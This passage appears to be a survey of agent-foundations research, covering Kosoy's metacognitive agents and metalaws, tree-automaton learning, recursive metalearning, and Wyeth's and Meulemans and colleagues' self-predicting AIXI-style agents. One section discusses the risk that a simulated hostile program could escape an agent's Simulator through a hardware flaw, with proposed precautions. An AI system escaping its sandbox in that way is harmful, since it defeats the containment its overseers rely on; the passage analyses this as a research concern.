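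Most of this theory consists of definitions and sketches from talks and short posts. *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) offered it to students as an idea that still needed a more detailed or rigorous write-up, but the program didn't get funding. In the undated funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists metacognitive agents among the research group's three main subjects and hopes they will explain logical uncertainty, symbolic reasoning and how to avoid traps.

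### Two interfaces and one belief

A metacognitive agent has an outer interface to the world and an inner interface for running programs, and it holds a single joint belief covering both. In the Bayesian version, this belief consists of a probability distribution over Γ, the set of computational universes, and an environment for each universe in Γ. The infra-Bayesian version uses credal sets instead of exact probabilities.

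For example, suppose a vault opens if the agent enters the digit that a certain program outputs, and destroys its contents if the agent enters any other digit. An agent that guesses a digit has a 10% chance of success, but one that believes "the code is the program's output" can run the program first.

### A prior in quotation marks

The agent also needs a prior over environments. Solomonoff's prior would be natural, but computing it requires knowing what all programs output. Kosoy's solution is to give the agent the definition of the prior instead of its values. A short program can draw environments at random from Solomonoff's prior if it can look up the outputs of other programs. Since a computational universe $y$ lists an output for every program, the sampling program can look them up in $y$. Let $\zeta^y$ be the distribution over environments that results. If Θ is the agent's belief about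 Γ, its overall belief is

$$y \sim \Theta,\qquad \text{environment} \sim \zeta^{y}$$

The agent's beliefs about the world are now "inside quotation", as Kosoy puts it. The agent holds the text of a program that defines those beliefs, and it can study that program like any other.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, and the prior gives $p$ twice the weight of $q$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

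$$\tfrac23\,y(p)+\tfrac13\,y(q)$$

where $y(p)$ and $y(q)$ are the bits that the two programs output next. If the agent has run $p$ and got 1, but has not had time to run $q$, the probability lies between 2/3 and 1. Running $q$ would settle it. The agent's uncertainty about the world therefore has two parts: the prior's own probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty about what the prior says, which more computing can reduce.

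This also changes what realizability requires, because the agent can hold the hypothesis "the world behaves like program $p$" even if $p$ is far too slow for it to run. If the world is computable, one of the agent's hypotheses describes it exactly, apart from uncertainty about what the program outputs. "The world is a random draw from Solomonoff's prior" is also a short hypothesis.

The agent's beliefs about computations remain unrealizable, because no program can produce all the true outputs. But the agent can experiment with programs much more freely than with the world. The method still needs a bridge rule. The program $p$ has to produce the agent's observations in response to its actions, so $p$ still includes any translation from physics to the agent's senses.

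### Planning around traps

If an agent must choose once between two doors and cannot tell which is the trap, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. An alternative standard is Bayes-optimality, which requires the agent to choose the plan with the highest expected reward under its prior. Such a plan exists even if the world contains traps, but finding it can take too long. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that approximating the best plan is NP-hard even for a few deterministic environments with few states each, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

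A metacognitive agent can investigate its own planning problem by running programs. Kosoy assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs does no permanent harm. An agent that survives long enough can then learn most facts about programs, including facts about its prior, and use them to come closer to the best plan.

In Kosoy's sketch of how this might work, the agent has a prior over environments that it can't learn safely by trial and error. But it can quickly compute the probabilities that the prior gives the next observation after any history of actions and observations. It treats these calculations as programs and looks for regularities among them. Kosoy calls a hypothesis about such regularities a metahypothesis.

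A robot is in a dark warehouse that could have any of several floor plans, each with a shaft the robot could fall into. With two actions and two possible sensor readings per step, there are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, histories of 20 steps, so the robot can't check them all. But it can simulate a few thousand, and falling down a simulated shaft does no damage. The simulations may show that in every floor plan, moving forward is safe after the sensor reads "firm". The robot can then learn the real floor plan by exploring the warehouse using only moves that this rule allows.

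The robot needs one algorithm to find the rule and another to act on it. Finding the rule is reinforcement learning with a simulator, so the robot doesn't have to weigh the value of exploring against its risks. Acting on the rule is ordinary reinforcement learning in a world that the rule has made safe. Kosoy expects efficient algorithms for finding rules if each metahypothesis describes an environment that a small automaton can track, with credal sets for what it leaves open, and if some further assumptions hold. One of these must exclude password problems, which occur even in such environments with few states.

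The guarantee applies only when the agent's current beliefs about the world have a useful regularity of this kind, which the agent should then find and exploit. The general problem is NP-hard, so one would not expect a guarantee in every case. The simulations are also only as reliable as the prior. If none of the robot's floor plans includes a shaft where the real one is, simulation will not reveal it.

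### Between ignorance and omniscience

Kosoy defines a metalaw to specify how well a metacognitive agent should do. In infra-Bayesianism, a law assigns to each policy a credal set over the histories that could result from it. A metalaw Λ assigns to each policy π a credal set over pairs, each consisting of a computational universe and a complete history of both interfaces. It can therefore describe the world, the agent's computer and the connections between programs and events.

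One can turn a metalaw into an ordinary law for the outer interface in two ways. The law $\Lambda_?$ ignores computations by simply dropping the computational universe and everything that happens at the inner interface:

$$\Lambda_?(\pi)=\{\text{outer history under }\mu : \mu\in\Lambda(\pi)\}$$

The law $\Lambda_!$ assumes omniscience. If $y^*$ is the true computational universe, it keeps only the distributions in $\Lambda(\pi)$ that give $y^*$ the highest probability, and conditions them on $y^*$:

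$$\Lambda_!(\pi)=\{\text{outer history under }\mu(\cdot\mid y^*) : \mu\in\Lambda(\pi),\ \mu(y^*)\text{ maximal}\}$$

Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, the agent observes a number from the world and receives a reward of 1 if it correctly predicts the bit that program $P$ outputs for that number. For 500 of the numbers, $P$ takes a second to run, which the agent has time for. For the others, it would take a thousand years. The agent has no other information about these outputs.

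| Standard | Best policy | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore computations ($\Lambda_?$) | Guess every bit at random | 500 |
| Metalaw (Λ) | Run $P$ when it is fast, guess otherwise | 750 |
| Assume omniscience ($\Lambda_!$) | Give the correct bit every time | 1,000 |

An agent that never uses its computer has no regret under $\Lambda_?$, so that standard is too weak. Under $\Lambda_!$, even the best feasible agent has a regret of 250 per 1,000 rounds, and Kosoy notes that demanding low regret under $\Lambda_!$ leads back to AIXI. Low regret for the metalaw only requires the agent to run the programs worth running.

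The target is also higher when there is more to learn. If a fast program happens to agree with $P$ on the difficult numbers, a second metalaw that includes this fact guarantees a reward of 1,000. To have low regret for that metalaw too, the agent must discover and use this fact, as in Kosoy's 2019 example of a short, slow program and a long, fast one.

The definitions are exact, but Kosoy compares the three standards informally. Kosoy adds that ordinary infra-Bayesian theory could in principle express the same requirement using beliefs more general than credal sets, but that people would be unlikely to guess the right form without starting from metacognitive agents.

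### What logical induction leaves unanswered

Logical induction also concerns beliefs about computations, and Kosoy thinks it might have a useful role in this theory. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists what it doesn't provide:

- Its guarantees are about the quality of beliefs. An agent needs guarantees about how well it achieves its goals in the world.
- It has no useful rates of convergence and does not choose which programs to run.
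- It is not designed to be computationally feasible.
- It does not use what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

The list is fair, but so far it describes what Kosoy wants from metacognitive agents more than what they have achieved. Metalaws make the requirement about goals precise. For the other three, Kosoy has proposed definitions and research directions, but the proved results cover only much simpler learners.

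The two approaches may also be closer than the list suggests. In a later comment on the agenda, Kosoy reported that Appel's work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds had important connections to logical induction and was beginning to give a unified account of both.

### Learning about programs by asking questions

A feasible agent needs a class of hypotheses about programs that is rich enough to be useful and simple enough to learn. Kosoy suggests starting with tree automata. An ordinary finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. A tree automaton does the same for nested expressions, working from the innermost parts outward.

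For example, the last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of its parts, so a tree automaton with ten states can find the last digit of any expression made of whole numbers, plus signs and multiplication signs. In $(3\times8+5)\times7$, which equals 203, the successive last digits are 4, 9 and 3. An agent that knows this automaton can find the last digit of a product of a million numbers without computing the product or handling a number above 81.

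There are many impossibility results for learning automata, but learning is feasible if the learner can ask two kinds of question. It can ask what the unknown automaton outputs for a particular input, and it can propose a complete automaton and ask for an input on which it is wrong. Known algorithms then find a correct automaton with a number of questions polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton.

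A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind of question by running a program. Its computer can't supply counterexamples directly, but the agent can often get them in other ways. If it cares about programs drawn from a known distribution, it can test its proposal on programs sampled from that distribution. A proposal that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 0.2% chance of passing 300 tests. If the agent instead has to predict the outputs of a series of programs and sees the right answer after each prediction, every mistake is a counterexample, so the number of mistakes is at most polynomial in the size of the automaton.

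Kosoy asks whether the same method could work for planning. The agent would use an automaton to simplify its prior over environments and find the best plan for the simplified version. If the plan does worse under the original prior than under the simplified one, and the agent can trace the failure to a particular wrong prediction about a program, it has a counterexample and can revise the automaton. Whether this can work is an open question.

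The number of states is also a poor measure of difficulty. An automaton that tracks 30 independent switches is easy to describe but has $2^{30}$ states, or about a billion. Kosoy therefore hopes for algorithms whose number of questions depends on the length of the automaton's description. One possible language for such descriptions is string machines, which build automata and more powerful devices out of diagrams.

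### What efficient learners can do so far

The closest proved results are about predicting sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) considers sequences in which a small automaton can work out each symbol from the digits of its position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 0110 1001 1001 0110, the symbol at position $i$ (counting from 0) is 1 if $i$ has an odd number of 1s in binary. A two-state automaton can compute this. For example, one million has seven 1s in binary, so the symbol at position one million is 1.

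Kosoy's predictor doesn't know the automaton. It divides the past into blocks of length 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps a dictionary of the different blocks it has seen. To predict the next symbol, it finds the known blocks that match the current unfinished ones and takes a vote. If we divide the Thue–Morse sequence in this way, only two different blocks of each length occur, so the dictionaries stay tiny. If the smallest automaton has $m$ states and reads positions in base $k$, the number of mistakes in the first $n$ symbols is at most a constant times

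$$k\,m\log(m+1)\,(\log n)^2$$

For the first million symbols of Thue–Morse, this is a constant times about 2,500. A second algorithm covers sequences built from a short list of copy-and-join rules, such as "A is 01, B is AA, C is BB". It makes at most about $m\log n$ mistakes, where $m$ is the size of the smallest such list, and does not need to know the base.

*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a predictor that needs very little time and memory on highly structured sequences, but covers a narrower class than an algorithm from the second paper in the series. Whether greater efficiency always requires a narrower class is still an open question.

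If we number some programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, their outputs form a sequence, so these results are in a sense about learning computations. But the predictors can't choose which programs to run, and they only handle sequences without randomness.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that chooses actions. In each round, the learner picks a point $x$ in a ball and observes an outcome $y$ in another ball. The average outcome must satisfy linear equations in $x$ and $y$ that the learner doesn't know, and an adversary chooses whatever the equations leave open. The learner's regret is the difference between its reward and the reward that someone who knew the equations could guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak proved that, under a further technical condition on the equations, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and its regret over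 $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so with 100 times as many rounds, the regret per round is about a tenth as large.

No algorithm could have a much better dependence on $T$. Kosoy and Pathak also showed that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. Their setting has no traps, because the learner's actions in one round don't affect its options in the next.

In the post announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy plans to extend these methods to richer languages and then to reinforcement learning with incomplete hypotheses. Metacognitive agents would come next, followed by physicalist ones.

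### Using what one has learned to learn

A good mathematician who discovers one theorem often gets better at finding others. An agent that has learned the rule for last digits might likewise guess that similar rules hold for remainders after division by 3 or 7. Kosoy's notion of recursive metalearning, first presented in a 2023 talk, is meant to capture how learning one thing can help an agent learn others.

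It requires the agent to consider hypotheses of the form "whatever belief program $p$ outputs is correct", even when the agent hasn't run $p$. Such a hypothesis is partly about itself, because the belief that $p$ outputs may concern $p$. To define it, let θ be a probability distribution over computational universes. In each universe $y$, the output $y(p)$ describes some credal set. Averaging these sets with the weights from θ gives another credal set

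$$\kappa_p(\theta)=E_{y\sim\theta}\big[y(p)\big]$$

A distribution is compatible with the hypothesis if it belongs to the set that it predicts, so that

$$\theta\in\kappa_p(\theta)$$

For example, suppose $p$ outputs either A, which stands for "program $q$ outputs 1 with probability at least 90%", or B, which stands for "program $q$ outputs 1 with probability at most 20%". If θ gives A a probability of $a$, the condition is that the probability of $q$ outputting 1 lies between

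$$0.9\,a \quad\text{and}\quad a+0.2\,(1-a)$$

If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely, this range is 45% to 60%. After the agent runs $p$ and sees A, the range is 90% to 100%.

For any such $p$, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one distribution meets the condition. The same theorem shows that reflective oracles exist. The distributions that meet the condition form a credal set, so the agent can treat "the belief that $p$ outputs is correct" as an ordinary hypothesis about computations. Kosoy outlines this argument.

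Now suppose each hypothesis $H$ comes with a prior $\zeta_H$ over more specific hypotheses, the ones to investigate next if $H$ is true. A program can describe this prior, so by the same construction there is a metahypothesis that says, roughly, that $\zeta_H$ is the right prior to use. An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two requirements:

- It has a good regret bound for all its hypotheses, in terms of their complexity.
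- For every hypothesis $H$, the corresponding metahypothesis is also one of its hypotheses, and is not much more complex than $H$.

An agent that can learn $H$ can then learn to use $H$ to guide its further learning. This is a definition, and Kosoy has not shown that any feasible agent satisfies it. The definition also does not yet specify which regret bounds are good enough.

### Whether mathematics runs out

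Kosoy suspects that an agent that keeps improving its knowledge of programs would never run out of interesting things to learn, and has tried to state this as a theorem about the true computational universe $y^*$. A hypothesis is true here if limited computation cannot distinguish $y^*$ from a random draw from one of the distributions the hypothesis allows.

In the simplest formulation, every true hypothesis has a more specific true one that contains at least one more bit of information. This is correct but uninteresting, because one can always add the output of a single program that the first hypothesis does not specify. An agent that learned this way would only be memorizing facts.

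Asking for infinitely many new bits doesn't help, because an agent can get them all from a single fact. An agent that understands "if" but doesn't know what 2 + 2 is learns the output of every program of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0; otherwise do something else" once it learns that 2 + 2 = 4.

Kosoy's third formulation excludes this case by stating that for every true hypothesis Θ, there is a more specific true hypothesis Ξ that one can't reach by adding any finite number of observations to Θ. For example, suppose Θ contains the rule for last digits but leaves the tens digits of all larger expressions open. The rule for the last two digits, which a tree automaton with 100 states can express, is then such a Ξ, because adding a finite list of worked examples to Θ never implies it.

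The conjecture is that an agent of this kind always has some such discovery left to make, whatever it already knows. Kosoy considers this very probable but has not proved it. A proof would have to cover every true hypothesis in the agent's class, and the known limits on computation, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, are not enough to establish the conjecture.

### Simulator, Learner and Controller

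Kosoy has also outlined how a physicalist agent could learn in this way. Because of traps, a physicalist agent can't in general learn which physical universe it is in, but it can learn about mathematics if it has enough computing time. Kosoy therefore keeps the prior about the physical universe fixed and has the agent learn only hypotheses about Γ. The better the agent knows what programs output, the closer it can get to the best plan under the physical prior.

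The agent has three parts. The Simulator is a general-purpose computer for experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner chooses which programs the Simulator runs, analyzes the results and writes a program for the Controller. The Controller runs that program and is the only part connected to the agent's sensors and actions. Only the Simulator and Learner are active during an initial training period of length τ, after which the Controller takes over.

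The Learner must again satisfy a regret bound. For every true hypothesis about mathematics in some class, as τ grows, the agent's loss should approach the loss it could achieve by exploiting that hypothesis. The rate may depend on the complexity of the hypothesis and on the time it takes to run the programs that would test it. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt. Kosoy states this requirement formally but doesn't prove that any Learner meets it.

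Randomness needs special treatment. The Learner has to choose its experiments at random, because otherwise the worst case would include programs that misbehave on exactly the inputs it tests. But a random sample is occasionally misleading. If this happens with probability 0.001 and the universe contains a million copies of the agent, about a thousand of them will be misled, and a physicalist agent can't treat that as an unlikely event. Kosoy therefore evaluates a policy μ by the formula

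$$\min_{\pi}\big(\text{loss}(\pi)+d_{TV}(\pi,\mu)\big)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the behavior of two policies. A policy that goes wrong with probability 0.001 then counts as at most 0.001 worse than the same policy without the error.

Kosoy expects this design to handle a puzzle about when an agent should stick to a plan. A predictor called Omega looks up a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for \$100. If the digit is even, Omega pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. Before computing the digit, the agent should plan to pay, because that plan is worth \$4,950 on average. Once the agent knows the digit is odd, paying only loses it \$100. According to Kosoy, the agent would learn to refuse if Omega used the same digit forever, but would keep paying if Omega used a new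 digit each time. Kosoy left the exact conditions for further research.

### The cost of ignoring side effects

When this agent evaluates a policy, it ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator. Kosoy's main reason is that learning requires unlimited experiments, and an agent that had to consider the consequences of each one would face traps in its own thinking. The agent must also be able to trust the Simulator's reports. Kosoy argues that the standard is fair because it depends on the agent's decisions rather than on how the agent reaches them.

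This design loses some of what earlier versions had gained. In Soares's game Heating Up, the agent would ignore the heat its Simulator produces. Ogren's revision of physicalism allows an agent to object to running a detailed simulation of a person in pain, but under this design the agent ignores such simulations if they run in the Simulator.

Some programs could also do damage in the outside world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that an agent convinced that its computations never have side effects might simulate a hostile agent that escapes from the simulation, for example by exploiting a hardware flaw. One precaution would be to vary the exact code randomly each time, so exploits that depend on precise details would usually fail.

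Kosoy considers the danger limited because the Learner receives no observations of the outside world during training, so nothing inside the Simulator is likely to find out how to attack the real computer. After training, the agent does take into account which program the Controller runs. Kosoy adds that the agent might be able to modify itself to become safer, though this would probably require a carefully designed prior.

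The argument about training is plausible, but it conflicts with the sketch of how to handle traps. In that sketch, Kosoy suggests that a realistic agent should keep simulating as it acts, starting from the history it has already observed. The robot in the warehouse would then run simulations based on its actual sensor readings, and a hostile program in one of them could have information about the real world.

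## Universal agents that predict their own actions, 2025 to 2026

Kosoy's metacognitive agents have to learn about programs because they can't run them all. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) instead asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. The resulting agents resemble AIXI, except that they also predict their own actions.

Wyeth studies these agents because some problems of embedded agents seem unrelated to limited computation. For example, radiation can flip bits in an agent's memory however fast the agent computes. The same may be true of some questions about what an agent can infer from its own existence or actions.

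### One sequence of actions and observations

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only the observations and rewards. An obvious change is to apply Solomonoff's method to everything that happens, as a single sequence

$$a_1\,e_1\,a_2\,e_2\,a_3\,e_3\ldots$$

where $a_t$ is an action and $e_t$ is the observation and reward that follow it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It isn't among its own hypotheses, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the agent never learns to predict its observations, even if these follow from its actions by a computable rule. Nobody knows whether the agent would actually choose such actions.

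Wyeth solves this problem with a reflective oracle. Like the agents that Leike and colleagues described in 2016, Wyeth's agent uses a mixture of all programs with access to the oracle. Its hypotheses therefore include its own behavior, and its predictions converge to the truth along the history it actually experiences.

The agent, called self-reflective AIXI, follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. If $\xi$ is the mixture, $h$ is the history so far, and $\gamma_i$ is the weight on the reward at step $i$, it chooses

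$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\ E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\ \Big|\ h,a\Big]$$

The agent chooses only its current action and predicts its later actions as it predicts everything else. In sequential evidential decision theory, the agent also plans all its later actions. Wyeth prefers the one-step rule because the agent may not control what it does later.

The division by zero in the five-and-ten problem can't occur here, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, though that probability may be tiny. Wyeth leaves open what happens if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action.

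### A robot that can't rely on itself

Samuel Alexander suggested the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for cleaning such a room, but half the time it does damage instead and gets −20. Entering is then worth −5 on average. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it values entering at 10, on the plan that it will behave properly, and keeps going back. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its past actions that it often misbehaves in these rooms, and it then stays out.

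Wyeth models this corruption as a function $f$ that may replace the agent's chosen action with another. If $f$, the environment and the agent's policy are computable with the oracle, and $f$ always gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, then the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, which includes the effects of later corruption. The random errors help by making the agent try every action.

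The agent still doesn't correct for a systematic error. If someone crosses its wires so that "left" and "right" are always swapped, it selects "left" when it wants to go left, and goes right. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened" version of AIXI handles this by recalculating which actions it meant to take and treating the swap as part of the environment. Wyeth thinks the simpler agent's choice is reasonable, because a decision theory should tell us which action we would want if we were in control. Such a theory is less helpful to a robot with crossed wires, which needs the kind of revisable bridge rule that Bensinger wanted.

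### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own actions may trust itself too little. In an example that Diffractor suggested to Wyeth, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Reaching the island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 40% chance that it would swim, it values jumping in at 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned its later actions would jump, but it would also go back into the radioactive rooms.

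Wyeth tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain what its environment is and that it will keep following its own decision rule. Wyeth has since found a gap in the proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The example suggests how it could fail. Suppose the agent is 99% certain that it follows its rule, and the rule tells it to stay. Jumping would contradict the 99% hypothesis, so when the agent considers jumping, only the other 1% of its beliefs count. If it expects to sink based on those beliefs, it stays, which confirms that it follows its rule. As in the five-and-ten problem, the bad belief about jumping survives because the agent acts on it.

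In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also chooses one step at a time and predicts the rest of its behavior. They hoped it would usually learn to plan as well as AIXI, because once it has learned to predict its one-step improvements, improving on them by another step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues at Google proved that this can fail for any fixed number of steps. For some choice of the universal machine that defines simplicity, there is a computable environment in which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though the true environment is among its hypotheses.

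If the number of steps the agent plans ahead grows without limit, its policy approaches the best one according to its beliefs. But an agent that plans many steps ahead again assumes that it will control its actions throughout those steps.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues developed a general theory of such agents, which they call embedded universal predictive intelligence. A hypothesis in this theory is a universe $\lambda$, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent's prediction is the mixture

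$$\rho(h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

where $w$ is the prior. The mixture supplies both a model of the environment, $\rho(e_t\mid h,a_t)$, and a model of the agent itself, $\rho(a_t\mid h)$. The agent updates on its own actions too:

$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

An action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world. When the agent considers an action, it shifts its beliefs toward universes in which it takes that action, so it behaves as if its choice determined which universe it lives in. Meulemans and colleagues offer this as an alternative to reasoning about what would follow if a fixed program had a different output. The agent is uncertain about which program it is, but the oracle supplies each program's predictions, so this is ordinary uncertainty about which hypothesis is true rather than logical uncertainty.

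The agent's beliefs about itself matter most when the world contains similar agents. If a universe $\lambda$ combines a policy $\pi$ with an environment $\nu$, Meulemans and colleagues measure their structural similarity by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the agent, and the environment consists mainly of a copy of it. Describing the two separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing them together takes little more than 1,000, so $S$ is close to 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff prior always includes universes with arbitrarily high similarity, whatever universal machine defines it.

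If an agent's prior takes this similarity into account, the usual upper bound on its total prediction loss falls by exactly $S$ bits. The loss itself may fall by less, or not at all, because the bound isn't always tight. Averaged over the prior, the joint predictions are never worse than separate ones.

### Learning to cooperate with a copy

In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Neither agent knows they are identical. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other having the same policy, and otherwise assumes the two policies are independent draws from some distribution.

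Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy. It earns 1 less, whatever the other player does, if the policies are independent. An agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

At first both may defect. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects for $k$ rounds against a player who also defects. After $k$ such rounds, the probability of a copy is

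$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

because a single draw explains both players' moves if they are copies, while otherwise two separate draws must have had the same result.

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and $m_k=0.05+0.95/2^k$. The probability of a copy is 40% after three rounds and just over 50% after four. Both agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ were below about 4.8%, they would defect forever, because some policies always defect and $m_k$ never falls below 0.05. The outcome depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favors a large $\alpha$.

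A Cartesian agent can learn to cooperate in the same way if it gives enough weight to an environment that copies its action. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that in their general setting, where agents don't know the rules of the game, the two kinds of agent can reach exactly the same outcomes. But the Cartesian agent wrongly believes that its action causes the other agent's matching action, and giving a copying environment so much weight in advance is harder to justify.

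### What the theorems on play guarantee

Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts them. These include beliefs about how the other agents' choices correlate with its own. Mutual cooperation between copies is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

They proved that agents of this kind approach such an equilibrium in repeated games where every agent sees all the moves, provided that each agent has a grain of truth and gives every action some probability. If all the agents also have the same beliefs about the game, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium, a stricter standard that uses one shared account of what the others would do if an agent deviated. That account has to come from outside the theory, for example from a designer who requires all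 the agents to run the same code.

When agents have private observations and may be wrong about their rewards, a similar convergence theorem holds, but it guarantees much less. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. As in Leike and colleagues' game of matching pennies, the belief that departing from its routine could be disastrous can keep an agent from ever doing so. Predicting its own actions can make this worse, because the agent may treat a departure as evidence that it is in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, but note that this can be unsafe.

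### A predictor that its own hypotheses can consult

The convergence theorems require a class of universes that includes the agents themselves. Meulemans and colleagues showed that a reflective oracle provides one, and they also constructed an alternative to the oracle, the reflective universal inductor. Wyeth, Hutter and others had separately used reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI a grain of truth in their 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth.

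The new oracle answers questions only about the mixture $\rho$, which is itself a mixture of programs that use the oracle, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about any program that uses it. When the new oracle is asked whether $\rho$ gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$, it follows the same rule as a reflective oracle and may answer at random only if the probability is exactly $p$. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, though there may be more than one.

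The two oracles handle endless computations differently. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 60% and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may assign the output 1 any probability from 60% to 100%. In the new construction, the program contributes 60% to the prediction of 1 and nothing to the prediction of 0, as in Solomonoff's original method.

This inductor is roughly halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction. Like the first, it is an uncomputable mixture of programs weighted by simplicity. As in logical induction, where traders respond to market prices, the hypotheses respond to the predictor's own probabilities, and the predictor has to find probabilities that remain right after the hypotheses respond.

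Both constructions also restrict how the hypotheses can respond. Traders' orders must be continuous in the prices. A program that consults the new oracle must fix a limit on its number of questions before it produces each bit. Without a limit, a program could repeat one question until the answer was 1. It would be certain to finish if the chance of a 1 were one in a billion, but it would never finish if the chance were zero. Proofs that a consistent set of probabilities exists generally fail if the probability of finishing can jump like this.

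The limit on questions prevents an agent from planning exactly over an infinite future, but the agent can plan further ahead and approximate better as time passes. Meulemans and colleagues proved that such agents still have a grain of truth and approach the same kind of equilibrium. These agents must all share one prior and one oracle, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors. Meulemans and colleagues list the shared oracle as a limitation of both methods, and Kosoy also objected to it.

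### Actions as beliefs that come true

A 2026 research proposal starts from logical induction and aims to describe how a system that only predicts could come to have actions and goals, which most theories take as given. Suppose a motor lifts a robot's arm at noon whenever a logical inductor gives "the arm will rise at noon" a probability above 50%. The inductor can learn that the statement comes true when the inductor believes it. The proposal treats a belief of this kind as an action. It defines a goal, roughly, as a statement that the inductor considers likely and that depends on its actions.

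The definition is too broad, since a published forecast of a bank run can also come true because people believe it. The proposal suggests excluding such cases by specifying the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, but doesn't work out how to do this.

In the example, a probability near 1 and a probability near 0 are both correct once the inductor adopts them, so accuracy alone does not determine which action it takes. The action may depend on which traders have the most money, and in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm this depends partly on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. The proposal treats this order as the source of the agent's preferences. An inductor that takes \$5 instead of \$10 every day, as in Garrabrant's example, would then prefer the \$5.

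This removes the failure by redefining it as a preference. According to the proposal, if the agent's habit caused prediction errors, other traders would profit from them and might eventually change its behavior. But Garrabrant's example has no such errors, because bets on what would happen after taking the \$10 always lapse. Under this redefinition, any self-confirming mistake would therefore count as a preference.

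Another difficulty with the proposal is that if having a choice means being uncertain where one's own reasoning will lead, a logical inductor has less and less choice as its beliefs settle. One suggested remedy is to return to earlier theories in which a reasoner is always very slightly uncertain about its own beliefs.

### Where the cost of computing goes

None of these agents has to limit how much it computes. For the agents of Wyeth and of Meulemans and colleagues, an oracle removes the need. Wyeth first tried to design an AIXI-like agent that would send a few bits of advice to a slower reasoner, but concluded that an agent with AIXI's computing power has little use for help. For the same reason, such an agent doesn't need a calculator or a notepad.

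Wyeth also disputes Soares's game Heating Up, in which an agent loses its prizes if it thinks too hard. Wyeth argues that an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs would learn that some of them produce heat, and that the game is unfair to one that doesn't control them. This is a reasonable defense of approximations, but the ideal agent doesn't choose its computations, so its theory provides no rule for deciding when a calculation is worth the heat it produces. Wyeth's improved version of the game, in which overheating causes unintended actions, replaces this problem with one about corruption.

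Every agent in a world with limited computing power is limited too, so Wyeth worries that a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be a "theory of nothing". One could study limited agents as their computing power grows, but the result might depend on how fast the rest of the world's computing power grows. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising for limited agents. Wyeth expects a good theory that assigns probabilities to the results of computations to be hard to find, because current methods that outperform every polynomial-time rule take exponential time.

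Meulemans and colleagues limit how often a program may query the oracle, but the program can compute without limit between queries, and querying doesn't reduce the agent's reward. They note that real predictors such as language models can benefit from reasoning step by step about what others will do, because extra computation brings an imperfect prediction closer to the ideal one, but that this reasoning is redundant for their ideal agent. They also expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the theory would still hold.

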